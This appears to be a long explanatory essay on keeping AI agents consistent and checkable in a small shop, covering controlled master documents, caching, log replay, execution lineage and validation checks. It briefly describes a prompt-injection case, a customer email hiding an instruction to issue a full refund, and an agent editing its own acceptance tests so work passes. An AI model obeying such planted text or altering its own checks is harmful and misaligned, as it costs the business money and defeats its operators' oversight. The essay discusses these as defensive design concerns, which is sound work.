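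The procedure was part of the problem. It was more than 50 pages long, linked to several other instructions, and listed more exceptions that needed no removal record than cases that needed one. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. A Boeing vice president told investigators that when people failed to follow the procedure, the company tried to clarify it or add to it, which made it increasingly complex. Regulators and Boeing's own disclosures cited it in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023.

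The system did sometimes work. Boeing found 62 occasions since 2018, on 28 airplanes, when staff had opened or removed a door plug and created all the right records. But these can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many openings went unrecorded, and the unrecorded opening in this case came to light only because the plug fell off.

The September 20 sign-off is probably the most instructive detail for work with agents. If an agent writes "approved logo attached" in its log, that entry is more text from the same model, and a supervisor who reads it is only checking one record against another. The supervisor should check the file that the supplier received.

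Boeing has revised the procedure and added training, but it also plans to change the plug itself. In the new design, the bolts hang from cords when someone removes them, so a missing bolt is visible, and workers can't fit the wall panel over the plug unless extra locking devices are engaged. These measures work even if nobody has read the 50 pages. An agent's operator can do something similar by changing its tools. For example, the tool for ordering mugs can attach the approved logo file automatically and accept no other, so the agent doesn't need an instruction to fetch the file first.

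### Delay, paperwork and outdated instructions

Document control slows work down. On the Sunday before the plug was opened, a Boeing supervisor followed the rules and determined that the rivet repair would have to wait for the door team to return during the week, because no qualified person was available. But the airplane kept moving along the production line, and each such delay gives somebody a reason to bypass the procedure.

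Waiting for approval would slow down a shop too. If only the owner can approve a price change and the owner is asleep, the agent can't match a competitor's sale until morning. Needing approval would also make the agent a less interesting experiment for a company like Andon Labs.

Procedures also grow longer over time. Each added exception is sensible on its own, but after ten years a procedure can run to 50 pages. Length is a problem for agents even though they read faster than mechanics, because long instructions take up context and give the model more passages to misapply. Separate tests measure whether agents follow written procedures at all.

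A master document may be out of date or contain a mistake, and every output copied from it will repeat the error. If the owner types $2.80 instead of $28 into the price list, an agent that copies the list will give every caller a 90% discount, whereas an agent working from memory might have quoted most of them the right price. But the error is easy to correct, since the owner fixes one line, and easy to trace if each quote carries the version number of the list it came from.

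Slow approval makes outdated documents more likely. Annex 22 is an example. Its ban on language models dates from the first half of 2025, and the final text will appear in 2027 at the earliest, after several new generations of models. A regulator has good reasons to take that long over a rule for medicines, but if a shop took as long to approve a new return policy, its agent would keep quoting terms that the owner had abandoned.

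The sensible amount of control depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The European draft likewise treats critical and non-critical applications differently. In a shop, prices, refund terms, employment warnings and anything sent to a printer should probably have a master copy, but greetings and replies to compliments don't need one.

### Four controlled artifacts for a shop

A shop run by an agent could start with four controlled artifacts. The last column of this table lists practices established in drug and device manufacturing. Using them for an agent's shop is a proposal by analogy.

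| Artifact | What the agent may do | Nearest established practice |
|---|---|---|
| Logo file | Insert it by reference, never redraw it | Signed specimen of each label in the master record |
| Price list | Read it; only one owner may change it | Change review by the original approvers |
| Message templates | Write in the free fields only | Ingredient amounts that may vary within justified limits |
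| Decision register | Add entries, never edit old ones | Batch records in which corrections stay visible |

The owner approves one drawing of the moon as the logo, stores it as LOGO-01, version 1, and removes the agent's permission to generate another. When the agent orders mugs, it gives the ordering tool the identifier and the tool attaches the file. The tool can also compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one on record. Shirts need different artwork from receipts, so the owner may also have to approve a one-colour version and a very small one.

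This controls what the shop sends out, but a supplier may still redraw the artwork. Under the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), medical device manufacturers must examine labels for accuracy before releasing them, document the release, and inspect them again before use to prevent mix-ups. For the shop, a similar check would mean asking the printer for a sample and comparing it with LOGO-01 before paying for 200 mugs.

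One owner, either a person or a single agent with write access, makes all changes to the price list. Every other session can only read it. When someone phones to ask about the white mug, the agent looks up the price during the call instead of relying on a figure from earlier in its context.

Each price needs a start date, and the shop needs a rule for quotes that are still open. A customer might receive a quote of $28 on May 30, just before the price rises to $32 on June 1. Both prices are correct for their dates, but the customer will see a contradiction unless the first email said when the offer expired. The agent should therefore record, with each quote, which version of the price list it used. Software can also track which brochures and web pages depend on a price, so that they change when it does.

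A message template combines fixed wording, fields that a program fills in from a master document, and free fields that the agent writes. A reply about returns might begin with the agent's own response to what the customer wrote. The next sentence would use fixed wording: "You can return this item within [return period] of delivery." The program takes the period from the policy, so the model never generates it.

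The agent could still promise something else in the free sentence. A simple filter could reject any free text that contains a digit. That would catch "14 days" but miss "two weeks" and "whenever you like", so a stricter shop would also want to check the meaning. Customers will also ask questions that no template covers, and an owner who adds a template for each one will eventually have a small version of Boeing's procedure. It may be better to keep a dozen templates for statements that commit the shop to something and let the agent write the rest.

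Each entry in the decision register has a number, the decision, the reasons and facts behind it, the approver's name and an expiry date. For example, entry D-031 might read: "Refund broken mugs without asking for them back, because return postage costs more than the mug is worth. Approved by the owner. Expires December 31." The agent searches the register before deciding a new case.

The reasons matter because cases differ. The reason about postage shows that "refund without return" doesn't cover a broken $300 lamp, though it would seem to if the entry gave no reason. The expiry date guards against a decision remaining in force long after its reasons have stopped applying. If postage becomes cheaper in November, someone will review D-031 in December at the latest.

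When the shop changes a decision, the agent adds a new entry that names the one it replaces and leaves the old entry unchanged. Readers can then tell a deliberate change from a forgotten decision, and the entries provide the list of approved changes needed to test consistency over time. At Andon Market, a register of every warning would have given Luna a chance to find the warnings before making its first recommendation about the employee who was late.

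Someone has to approve the masters, but this should not take a small shop long. The owner would review a logo, a price list and perhaps a dozen templates once, and then only the changes, while the agent might send a thousand emails a month. The agent can draft the documents and propose changes to them, as Purolea's agents did, as long as a person reads each draft or change before it takes effect.

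## The case for recording, caching and replaying an agent's work

A person has to approve each master document, so a shop will have only a few dozen of them. In a month, an agent also produces thousands of smaller results, such as shipping estimates and summaries of customer complaints, that nobody has time to approve. Some engineers argue that the software around the model should store these results automatically and reuse each one as long as the facts behind it stay the same.

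Most agents keep their work in a transcript, and the model has to reconstruct earlier decisions from whatever part of it is in context. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, argue that many failures blamed on unreliable models are really "failures of system structure". Both work for ThruWire, a company in this business.

Suppose an agent estimates on Monday that shipping a mug costs $6.40. By Thursday, the program running the agent may have cut that estimate from the long transcript, or the transcript may also contain a later estimate of $7.10, with nothing to mark which one is current. If the program had stored the estimate as an object with an identifier and a list of its inputs, later steps could fetch it, and the program could detect when it was out of date.

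### The same model with different software

One way to test this diagnosis is to keep the model fixed and change only the software. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool that converts a written procedure into separate steps. Each step declares which stored results it reads and writes, and a program selects the next step.

One of their procedures assigns patients to care programs. A patient qualifies for complex care with either a high risk score or a recent acute illness. An agent that has the whole procedure and the patient's file in its context may treat the "or" as an "and", or rely on the doctor's referral note instead of the record of recent treatment. In the converted version, the complex-care step receives only the risk score and the record of recent treatment.

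The researchers ran 25 medical cases ten times each. With the written procedure, the agent succeeded in about 51% of single runs and got 16% of the cases right all ten times. With the converted procedure, the first figure rose to about 88% and the second to 72%. The sample is small, and much of the gain is in accuracy, which raises both figures. But the gap between them also shrank from 35 points to 16, so the agent became more consistent too. Conversion helped less where a procedure calls for judgment, such as deciding whether a mismatched business name is a typo or an invention.

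### Four kinds of caching

These results support the diagnosis, but the agent in that study still worked out every case from the beginning. A cache avoids this by storing earlier results and returning them when they are needed again. Engineers use the word for four different things:

| Kind | What the program stores | When it reuses it | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt caching | The model's intermediate calculations for the start of a text | The next request starts with the same text | A newly written answer |
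| Exact response caching | The answer | The whole request is identical | The same answer, word for word |
| Semantic caching | The answer | The request has a similar meaning | The same answer, perhaps to a different question |
| Plan caching | A procedure, without the details of one case | The task is of the same type | A new answer, reached by the same method |

Model providers offer prompt caching, also called prefix caching, to save computation. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), an agent sent about 90,000 tokens per task, and 88% of them were already in the provider's cache, which made a run about eleven times cheaper. But the model still generates each answer from scratch, so prompt caching does not make answers more consistent, and it can add small numerical differences.

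Exact response caching repeats an answer only when the request is identical. Like a fixed seed, it wouldn't have kept Luna's moon the same on a mug and a tote bag, because the two descriptions differ.

Exact matches can be very rare. *KGCache* (2026) reports none on two sets of questions, because no question appeared twice. A shop's cache should find more, since many customers will write "Are you open today?" But an agent's request to its model also contains standing instructions, the date and the conversation so far, and changing one word anywhere in the request prevents a match. If the cache also checks the model's name, switching models makes every stored answer unusable.

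### Questions that look alike

A semantic cache gets more matches by comparing meanings. A small model turns each question into a list of numbers, and the program measures how close two lists are, usually on a scale where 1 means identical. If a new question is close enough to an old one, the program returns the old answer. This helps keep answers consistent over time. A customer who asks on Monday how long they have to return a candle and one who asks on Thursday about "the return window for candles" would get the same reply.

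The trouble is that similar questions can need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of a customer who wants to pause a subscription and another who wants to cancel one. They tested a simple similarity threshold on about 210,000 requests:

| Requests | Similarity required | Answered from the cache | Answered wrongly from the cache |
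|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% |

Both percentage columns are shares of all requests, so a strict threshold looks good partly because the cache answers so few of them. Of the web searches that the cache did answer, 40% got a wrong answer at the loosest setting and 13% at the strictest. These rates overstate the errors, though, because the datasets label some interchangeable questions as different. For pairs with a similarity between 0.97 and 0.99, about 80% of the answers counted as errors were acceptable, so the strict settings are safer than they appear in the table.

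Xin and Abouelseoud also used a second small model to check doubtful matches before the cache returned an answer. A perfect checker would have raised the share of requests the cache answered by 20 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. A ready-made checker gained at most 3.1 points on the chatbot conversations and did worse than the simple threshold on the web searches. Training the checker on examples from the same source helped on all three public datasets, but made it worse on several years of customer-support tweets to Comcast. The share of similar questions that could reuse an answer rose from 1% in the training period to 5% later, so the old examples no longer matched the new questions well. A shop that changes its products and policies could have the same problem.

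Comparing names catches some of these errors. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) tested 20 pairs of easily confused questions, such as the prices of an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 16 Pro. A similarity score alone would have accepted all 20 pairs, but a check for mismatched names blocked 15. *SemanticALLI* (2026) explains that similarity captures the idea of a request but can miss the constraints that make an answer correct. In a shop, those constraints include the product, the date and whether the item was on sale, so a semantic cache is better suited to questions about parking than to questions about refunds.

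### Reusing a procedure

An agent can also save the plan it used for one job and reuse it for similar jobs. In *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025), a small model reduces each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation" for averaging the numbers in a document. If the keyword exactly matches that of a stored plan, another small model fills in the details of the new request. Otherwise, a large model makes a new plan. If that plan works, the program removes the names and numbers from it and stores it.

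This cut costs by half on average and kept about 97% of the accuracy the agent had when the large model planned everything. The large model was GPT-4o, which is now old. This also helps consistency, because the agent follows the same outline each time. The result can still vary, because a model adapts the outline and carries it out.

García-Carrasco and colleagues reduce the model's role by giving records of an agent's successful runs to a second agent, which writes a program that does the same job. One job was to move a phone's wake-up alarm by a given amount of time and turn the other alarms off. Most of the program is ordinary code, but where the request needs interpretation, a model chooses from a fixed list of options, such as "earlier" or "later".

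The researchers tested programs for three jobs on 30 new cases. The programs solved all 30, while the original agent solved 29. A typical run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The savings covered the cost of creating each program after 31 to 50 uses, depending on the job.

A program needs more than one recorded run to work from. With a record of one run, the alarm program solved only four of ten cases, because it treated details of that run as fixed. With three records, it solved all ten. Every test request used wording that already appeared in the full set of records, so the results don't show how the programs would handle new phrasing.

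This could work well for a shop's weekly stock order. The program for one of the three jobs, deleting songs by release year, never calls a model, so sampling can't make it vary. The agent that writes the programs does vary. For another of the jobs, it wrote programs of 20, 15 and 19 steps from the same records. All of them passed, but a business would do better to keep one program than to rewrite it each month.

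### Replaying a run from its log

Unlike a cache, which helps with future work, a log lets an engineer re-execute past work. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records everything an agent does as a list of events. The system adds to the list but never edits it, and computes the current state of the work from it, much as a bank computes a balance from a list of transactions.

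The method relies on hashes, short codes that, like the checksum for a logo file, change if any part of the text changes. Recording and replay work as follows:

1. Before calling the model, the program collects the whole request: the standing instructions, the messages, the model's name, the descriptions of the tools and the required format of the answer.
2. It computes a hash of that request, sends the request to the model and stores the response in the log under the hash.
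3. In a replay, the agent's code runs again. When it reaches a model call, the program hashes the new request and looks for a match in the log.
4. If there is a match, the program returns the stored response without calling the model.

Tool calls are stored the same way, under a hash of the tool's inputs, so replaying a refund doesn't pay the customer twice. Replay doesn't require a seed, a temperature setting or control of the server, so a business can replay an old run even if the provider has since withdrawn the model.

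ActiveGraph has two replay modes. In permissive mode, a request that matches nothing in the log goes to the model as a new call, which is useful to an engineer who has edited one prompt and wants to see what changes. In strict mode, the program compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. If the agent's code puts the current time into a prompt, the time and therefore the hash will be different on replay, and strict mode will stop at that event. To avoid this, the code has to take the time from the log.

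Permissive replay, which runs unmatched calls live, could be risky for an agent that sends emails, because one of those calls might email a real customer. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that stops by default when a call has no recorded response or a recorded response goes unused. It won't run an unrecorded tool that changes anything unless the operator has allowed it.

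Nakajima demonstrates ActiveGraph on an agent that researches three companies for an investor. Each run has 671 events, including 103 model calls, and produces an identical log. But the demonstration uses prerecorded responses, so it shows that the record-keeping works, not that the agent's research is any better. Nakajima also says that replay reproduces an existing log, and that running the agent again could turn out differently.

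### Starting again from the middle

A log also lets an engineer branch off from an old run. If the engineer wants to change something at step 150 of a 200-step run, the program restores the first 149 steps from the log and calls the model only from step 150 on. This helps with the earlier problem of testing a fix for a wrong return period. The engineer still needs many trials, because the model samples its answers, but each trial can start from the context in which the mistake happened instead of from the beginning of the week.

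*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same idea to find the step that caused a failure. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The refund tool paid out the money, but the agent's earlier decision to pay was the mistake.

To find that decision, Shah's program keeps the recorded steps up to a certain point, has the model choose the next step again, and lets the run continue to the end. It does this many times for each step and counts how often the bad refund still happens. Redoing an early, harmless step also lowers the count, because the agent then redoes every later decision too. The program therefore picks the last step where a new choice still makes a clear difference. It found the right step in artificial examples where Shah had planted the cause,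 but the paper has no such test on real failures.

Keeping a complete log has drawbacks. ActiveGraph always replays its log from the beginning and can't yet start from a saved checkpoint, so it would slow down after months of shop work. A complete log also contains whatever customers wrote. NovaFabric stores prompts and responses by default, and its scanner for secrets can miss passwords and personal data.

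### The same decision by another route

Some researchers use "replay" to mean running the agent afresh and comparing the new run with the old one. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, did this with 2,957 runs of two invented jobs at a financial firm. In one, the agent investigated a suspicious transaction and chose to escalate it, dismiss it or look further. In the other, it repaired faulty data records, quarantined them or passed them to a person.

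For each case, Khatchadourian checked whether every run reached the same decision, used the same set of tools and used them in the same order. These are some of the results:

| Model and job | Runs per case | Same decision | Same tools | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, transactions | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, transactions | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
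| Claude Sonnet 4, data records | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, data records | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

Agents often reached the same decision through different tool calls. In one case, a data record contained a negative trade price. Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. A firm that compared only the decisions would have missed this difference. In three other cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order every time but changed its decision.

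The rows aren't fully comparable, because an agent has more chances to give different answers when it is run more times. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, all its answers will match in 73% of three-run tests but only 43% of eight-run tests. The Claude models, which are from 2025, therefore scored lower on an easier test. Some of the agreement may also be false, because the test program filled in a default decision when it couldn't find one in a model's reply, and the logs don't record where it did so.

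The logs also lacked reliable records of the tools' inputs and results, so Khatchadourian couldn't tell whether a different route had given the agent different information. Anyone who wants to investigate such differences later has to record the inputs and results as well as the tools' names.

### When only the price changes

Rosen and Rosen's own proposal, execution lineage, combines stored results with hashes. It divides the work into steps, each of which produces one stored artifact and declares which earlier artifacts it may read. The program gives every step an identity:

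k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u})

Here σ_v is the specification of step v, such as its instructions, x_v is a hash of the step's inputs, and the k_u are the identities of the steps it directly depends on. The function h combines these into one hash, which is the identity of step v. If the store already has an artifact with that identity, the program returns it. Otherwise, it runs the step.

Suppose a shop's agent makes a brand sheet from the owner's brief, a price list from the owner's figures, and an email to a customer who asked about the white mug. The email depends on both the brand sheet and the price list. The owner then raises the price of the mug from $28 to $32. With invented three-character hashes, the identities change as follows:

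| Step | Identity at $28 | Identity at $32 | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand sheet | 7c1 | 7c1 | Returns the stored sheet |
| Price list | 40e | 9b2 | Makes a new list |
| Email about the mug | d55 | 1fa | Has the model write a new email |

The brief and the instructions for the brand sheet haven't changed, so its hash is the same and the program returns the old file with the old moon. The price list has a new input and therefore a new hash. The email's hash is calculated partly from the price list's hash, so it changes too, even though the customer's question is the same. An email about opening hours that uses only the brand sheet would not change.

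If the first email has gone out, the program can't recall it, but it can list every message that used price list 40e so the owner can decide which customers to contact.

The formula uses the identity of the price list rather than its content, so if the owner corrects the price of a candle, the email about the mug also gets a new identity, and the model may reword it for no reason. Storing each product's price as a separate artifact would prevent this. Failing to declare that the email depends on the price list is worse, because the email's identity then won't change when the list does, and the program will keep returning the version that says $28.

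### Two updates to a memo

Rosen and Rosen tested their system on a memo about whether a health network should offer more video appointments. They compared it with two ordinary agents that received the old memo and the current source material and rewrote the memo in one go. One also received a note describing the changes. All three used GPT-5.2 at a temperature of 0.7, and each performed every task three times.

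In the first task, the new information was about recruiting staff and had no bearing on the memo, so the right response was to leave the memo unchanged.

| System | Memo left unchanged | Recruiting material added | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs | 33.5 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with a note of the change | 0 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs | 55.0 seconds |
| Execution lineage | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs | 7.9 seconds |

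In the second task, somebody edited the criteria behind the memo's recommendation to require that the expansion be budget-neutral in its first year and include controls on how much patients used it. All three systems put the new requirements into the memo in every run, and all scored 1.00 for faithfulness to the sources. The ordinary agents were about twice as fast, taking 31 to 39 seconds compared with 74 for execution lineage. Execution lineage did better only at keeping the memo consistent with the other stored documents, such as the implementation plan. It scored 1.00 on that measure, and both ordinary agents scored 0.50.

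The tests favoured execution lineage. It received a graph showing that the memo didn't depend on recruiting, so leaving the memo alone was close to automatic. The ordinary agents had no graph and were asked for an update, so they wrote one. Their score of 0.50 also seems partly due to the set-up, because their job was to produce a new memo, not to maintain the documents around it. An agent told to change only what the new facts require might have done better, and Rosen and Rosen acknowledge that stronger agents could narrow the gap.

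The scores come from three runs per system, with one model and one subject, so they are weak evidence of how often such problems occur elsewhere. But the first task illustrates the risk that an agent maintaining documents for weeks will rewrite work that was already right, even if it knows what has changed.

### New decisions and old mistakes

These methods can make a new decision agree with an old one only if the old one is among the new one's inputs. Even a perfect log of Luna's warnings to its employee about lateness would not have changed the next recommendation unless something had brought those warnings into the context. Execution lineage can do that if someone has declared the list of warnings as an input to disciplinary decisions.

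That means someone has to work out the dependencies in advance. This is feasible for answering emails about returns, where the same few documents matter each time. It is much harder for choosing a shop's first products or commissioning a mural, and Rosen and Rosen accept that ordinary agents may still be better for open-ended exploration.

A cache repeats any mistake it contains, so it makes answers consistent without making them more accurate on average. Suppose a model gives the wrong return period 10% of the time and a hundred customers ask about it. If the model answers each customer separately, about ten get the wrong period. If the program caches the first answer and gives it to everyone, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets the wrong period and a 10% chance that all hundred do. The average number of wrong answers is ten in both cases.

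The cached version is much easier to check, however, because a person can review one answer before it goes to a hundred people. The shop could review only the few stored answers that commit it to something, and let the program reuse the rest without approval. It would also need to remove an answer when the policy behind it changes. A plain response cache doesn't record which policy an answer came from, so it would keep returning the old answer until someone deleted it or it expired.

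## The case for checking results and letting the method vary

Someone has to review a stored answer before a program repeats it to a hundred customers. Some engineers think this review is what matters, and that a business that checks every result has little need to make its agent's work repeatable. A customer who is owed $28 for a broken mug needs to receive $28, whether the agent read the returns policy before or after looking up the order.

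Steven Sklar, a software engineer, once thought that unpredictable output made language models unfit for precise work. In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), Sklar argues that the result has to be exact but the method can vary, since programmers have always written equally good applications in different languages. Sklar recommends having models write small programs, testing those programs, and giving them to agents as tools, so that any exact work runs the same way every time.

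### Checking a refund

Suppose a customer reports a broken mug and the shop's agent decides what to refund. The shop can use four kinds of control:

- An output schema describes the form an answer must take. Here it might require an order number, one of three decisions ("refund", "credit" or "refuse") and an amount in dollars. A program rejects anything else, but a refund of $280 has the right form and would pass.
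- A validation rule compares the content with known facts. One rule might say that a refund can't exceed what the customer paid, and another that each order gets only one.
- A test runs the agent on past cases with known answers before the shop adopts a new model or new instructions.
- A fixed program does the exact part itself. The agent gives the refund tool an order number, and the tool looks up the price and pays it. The agent can still choose the wrong order, but it can't get the amount wrong because it never supplies one.

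When an answer fails a check, the program can return the error to the agent and ask for another attempt. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the check passes every right answer but also misses a share m of the wrong ones. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

If an agent is right 90% of the time and a check misses one wrong answer in ten, 1.1% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 10% for the agent alone. If the agent is right only half the time, the same check leaves 9.1% of accepted answers wrong, because repeated attempts produce more wrong answers that could pass the check.

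A check based on outside facts can also catch a mistake that the agent makes on every attempt, which majority voting can't. If the agent keeps failing the check, the program should stop after a few tries and pass the case to a person.

### Where to put the check

In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) work out where such checks belong. They divide a process into stretches in which the model is unconstrained, each ending in a check. A result remains a draft until it passes, and no later step may build on it before then. They call this arrangement a "Deterministic Envelope".

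Before the work starts, someone decides which properties of the result matter. If π(y) stands for those properties of a result y, two results count as equivalent when

π(y) = π(y′)

For a refund email, π might pick out the decision, the amount and the deadline, and ignore the greeting.

Their worked example is a coding agent that has to make a payment system reject invalid IBANs, the account numbers used in international transfers. A change must meet seven conditions:

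1. The system rejects invalid numbers with a particular error code.
2. All the older tests still pass.
3. The change adds no software library from outside an approved list.
4. The system's public interface stays the same.
5. A security scan finds no new problem of medium or higher severity.
6. The agent has edited files in only one folder.
7. The agent has not edited the acceptance tests.

In one imagined run, the agent writes its own validation and passes the check. In another, it uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects the change even though the code may work. A third run passes with differently structured code, and the process treats it as equivalent to the first.

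An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own tests, because it could then make any result pass. For the same reason, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can't approve its own changes, and a shop's agent shouldn't be able to raise its own refund limit.

Some effects happen before a final check could stop them. An agent can throw away a draft, but it can't take back an email. Mandl and colleagues therefore choose the type of check by how easy a result is to check and whether the business can undo it. The shop examples in this table are additions:

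| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Accept automatically (a draft stock order) | Accept, then review a sample (product descriptions) |
| Can't be undone | Check strictly before acting (a file sent to the mug printer) | Human approval, or no model at all (dismissing an employee) |

Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is untested, but they cite measurements by Dhage, who repeated agent runs on regulated tasks under different controls. Restricting the agent to fixed stages, forcing its choice of tool and checking its output had mixed effects on repeatability. Checking the agent's plan against a schema before it could call any tool removed the remaining variation in most set-ups. The timing of a check therefore seems to matter a good deal, at least for repeatability.

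### Leaving the calculation to a program

A study of heart-disease risk gives better evidence for fixed programs. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 30 invented patient notes, each in Portuguese and English. The models had to pick out facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, estimate the patient's ten-year risk with the published SCORE2 formula, and assign one of three risk categories.

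The models found the facts almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1. Their categories were much less reliable. Agreement with a panel of cardiologists ranged from 0.40 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models also often stated one risk figure and then chose a category that didn't match it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure and category matched in only 15 of 40 answers.

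The researchers then put each model's extracted facts into a spreadsheet that applied the formula. For the 20 patients the formula applies to, agreement rose from 0.15–0.61 across the models to 0.85–0.90. The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, improved from 0.15 to 0.87, so the choice of model hardly mattered once the spreadsheet did the calculation.

The comparison favors the spreadsheet in two ways. The prompt didn't include the formula, so the models had to recall it. The researchers also ran the spreadsheet only on patients they knew were eligible, while a model on its own has to decide that first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly declined to use the formula for 55% of eligible patients, and a calculator can't help if the agent never calls it. Still, the results suggest fairly clearly that a shop should have the agent read the customer's email and a program calculate discounts, taxes and refund totals.

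### The insurance noise audit

Defenders of this view also point out that businesses already rely on people, who vary a lot. The best-known evidence comes from an insurance company and appears in *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same.

Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, was advising the insurer. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*, the study took place in 2015 and involved 48 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums. Each priced realistic cases like those they handled every day, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's description of the measure, which is the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums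 divided by the average of the two.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that the median difference between underwriters was 55%. If one underwriter asked for $10,000, a typical colleague might have asked for about $17,600 for the same policy. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by a median of 43%. Kahneman told the marketing magazine Contagious that the company's executives had expected a difference of about 10%, such as premiums of $10,000 and roughly $11,000. The median answer from 828 executives in various industries was also 10%.

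The audit is good evidence that human staff can be inconsistent, but it does little to support the claim that variation is harmless. Kahneman and his co-authors regard noise as a costly fault. A premium that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money on the claim, so the errors don't cancel out. The executives' guess also suggests that the company had not noticed the problem. Each premium presumably looked reasonable to whoever saw it, and nobody had compared two prices for the same case.

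### People and models on the same cases

The underwriters' 55% measures differences between people. According to an interview in McKinsey Quarterly, one person can also answer the same problem differently without recognising it. Repeated runs of one model are closer to this variation within one person, while a group of underwriters is more fairly compared with a set of different models.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) compared agreement among human examiners with agreement among language models. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam, using the same official rules and reference solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three models the researchers studied most closely.

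Almost all of the gap came from one of the three questions. On the other two, agreement was 0.75 among both the people and the models. The difficult cases were three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a situation the grading rules don't cover. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the higher range, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. With so few answers the exact figures are uncertain, but people were as consistent as models when the rules were clear. When the rules didn't cover a case, most models settled on the same reading, which matters for a shop because the owner may read the rules differently.

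In the heart-risk study, eight doctors classified the same patients. Their agreement with the cardiologists' panel ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, compared with 0.40 to 0.69 for the models. The best doctor did better than any model. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) similarly reports that model agents in decision-making tasks vary less than people and tend to choose whatever makes the most profit.

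A single model can still give different verdicts on the same question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models repeatedly judge which of two answers was better on 29 tasks, with nothing changed between attempts. Both models reversed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, because most of the reversals came from a few tasks, where the rate reached 46% and 56%.

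Changes over longer periods may be a bigger problem. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes work by Carissa Chen, who asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts. Across more than 800,000 queries, she found their answers inconsistent over time. Chen argues that a person asked whether a tomato is a vegetable would probably say the same thing six months later. That seems right, but people may be less consistent when setting insurance premiums.

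None of these results compares one model's repeated answers with one person's repeated answers to the same cases. The owner of a small shop would want that comparison, because the shop is replacing one manager rather than 48 underwriters. A human manager who told a customer on Monday that returns close after 30 days would probably remember it on Thursday.

### Same tools, different details

Whether variation is harmless also depends on what varies. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times, for 1,140 runs. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models.

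Yagubyan scored the order of tool calls with the Princeton group's edit method for trajectories, and the average was 0.87 out of 1. A second score covered arguments, the details an agent gives a tool, such as a date or a search phrase. It divides the number of details two runs share by the number of distinct details in both. Two calendar entries with the same date, time and length but different titles share three of five distinct details and score 0.6. Arguments averaged 0.69, so the agents usually followed the same steps but filled them in differently. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word.

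Yagubyan then split the model-task combinations by how stable the order of tool calls was. Runs in the stable group succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% in the other group. The consistency of the calls' arguments had no clear link with success (correlation 0.12). Yagubyan concludes that varying the steps is a warning sign but varying the details is harmless.

Both findings partly follow from how the study defined success. A run had to call certain required tools, so an agent that sometimes skipped one scored lower on both tool order and success. For arguments, the scoring checked only a few key details. When the task was to email Alice that a meeting had moved to 3pm, it checked the recipient and looked for "3pm" in the text, and would have ignored most other differences in the message. Variation in important arguments can still do harm, as when one run refunds $28 and another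 refunds $280 using the same tool at the same step.

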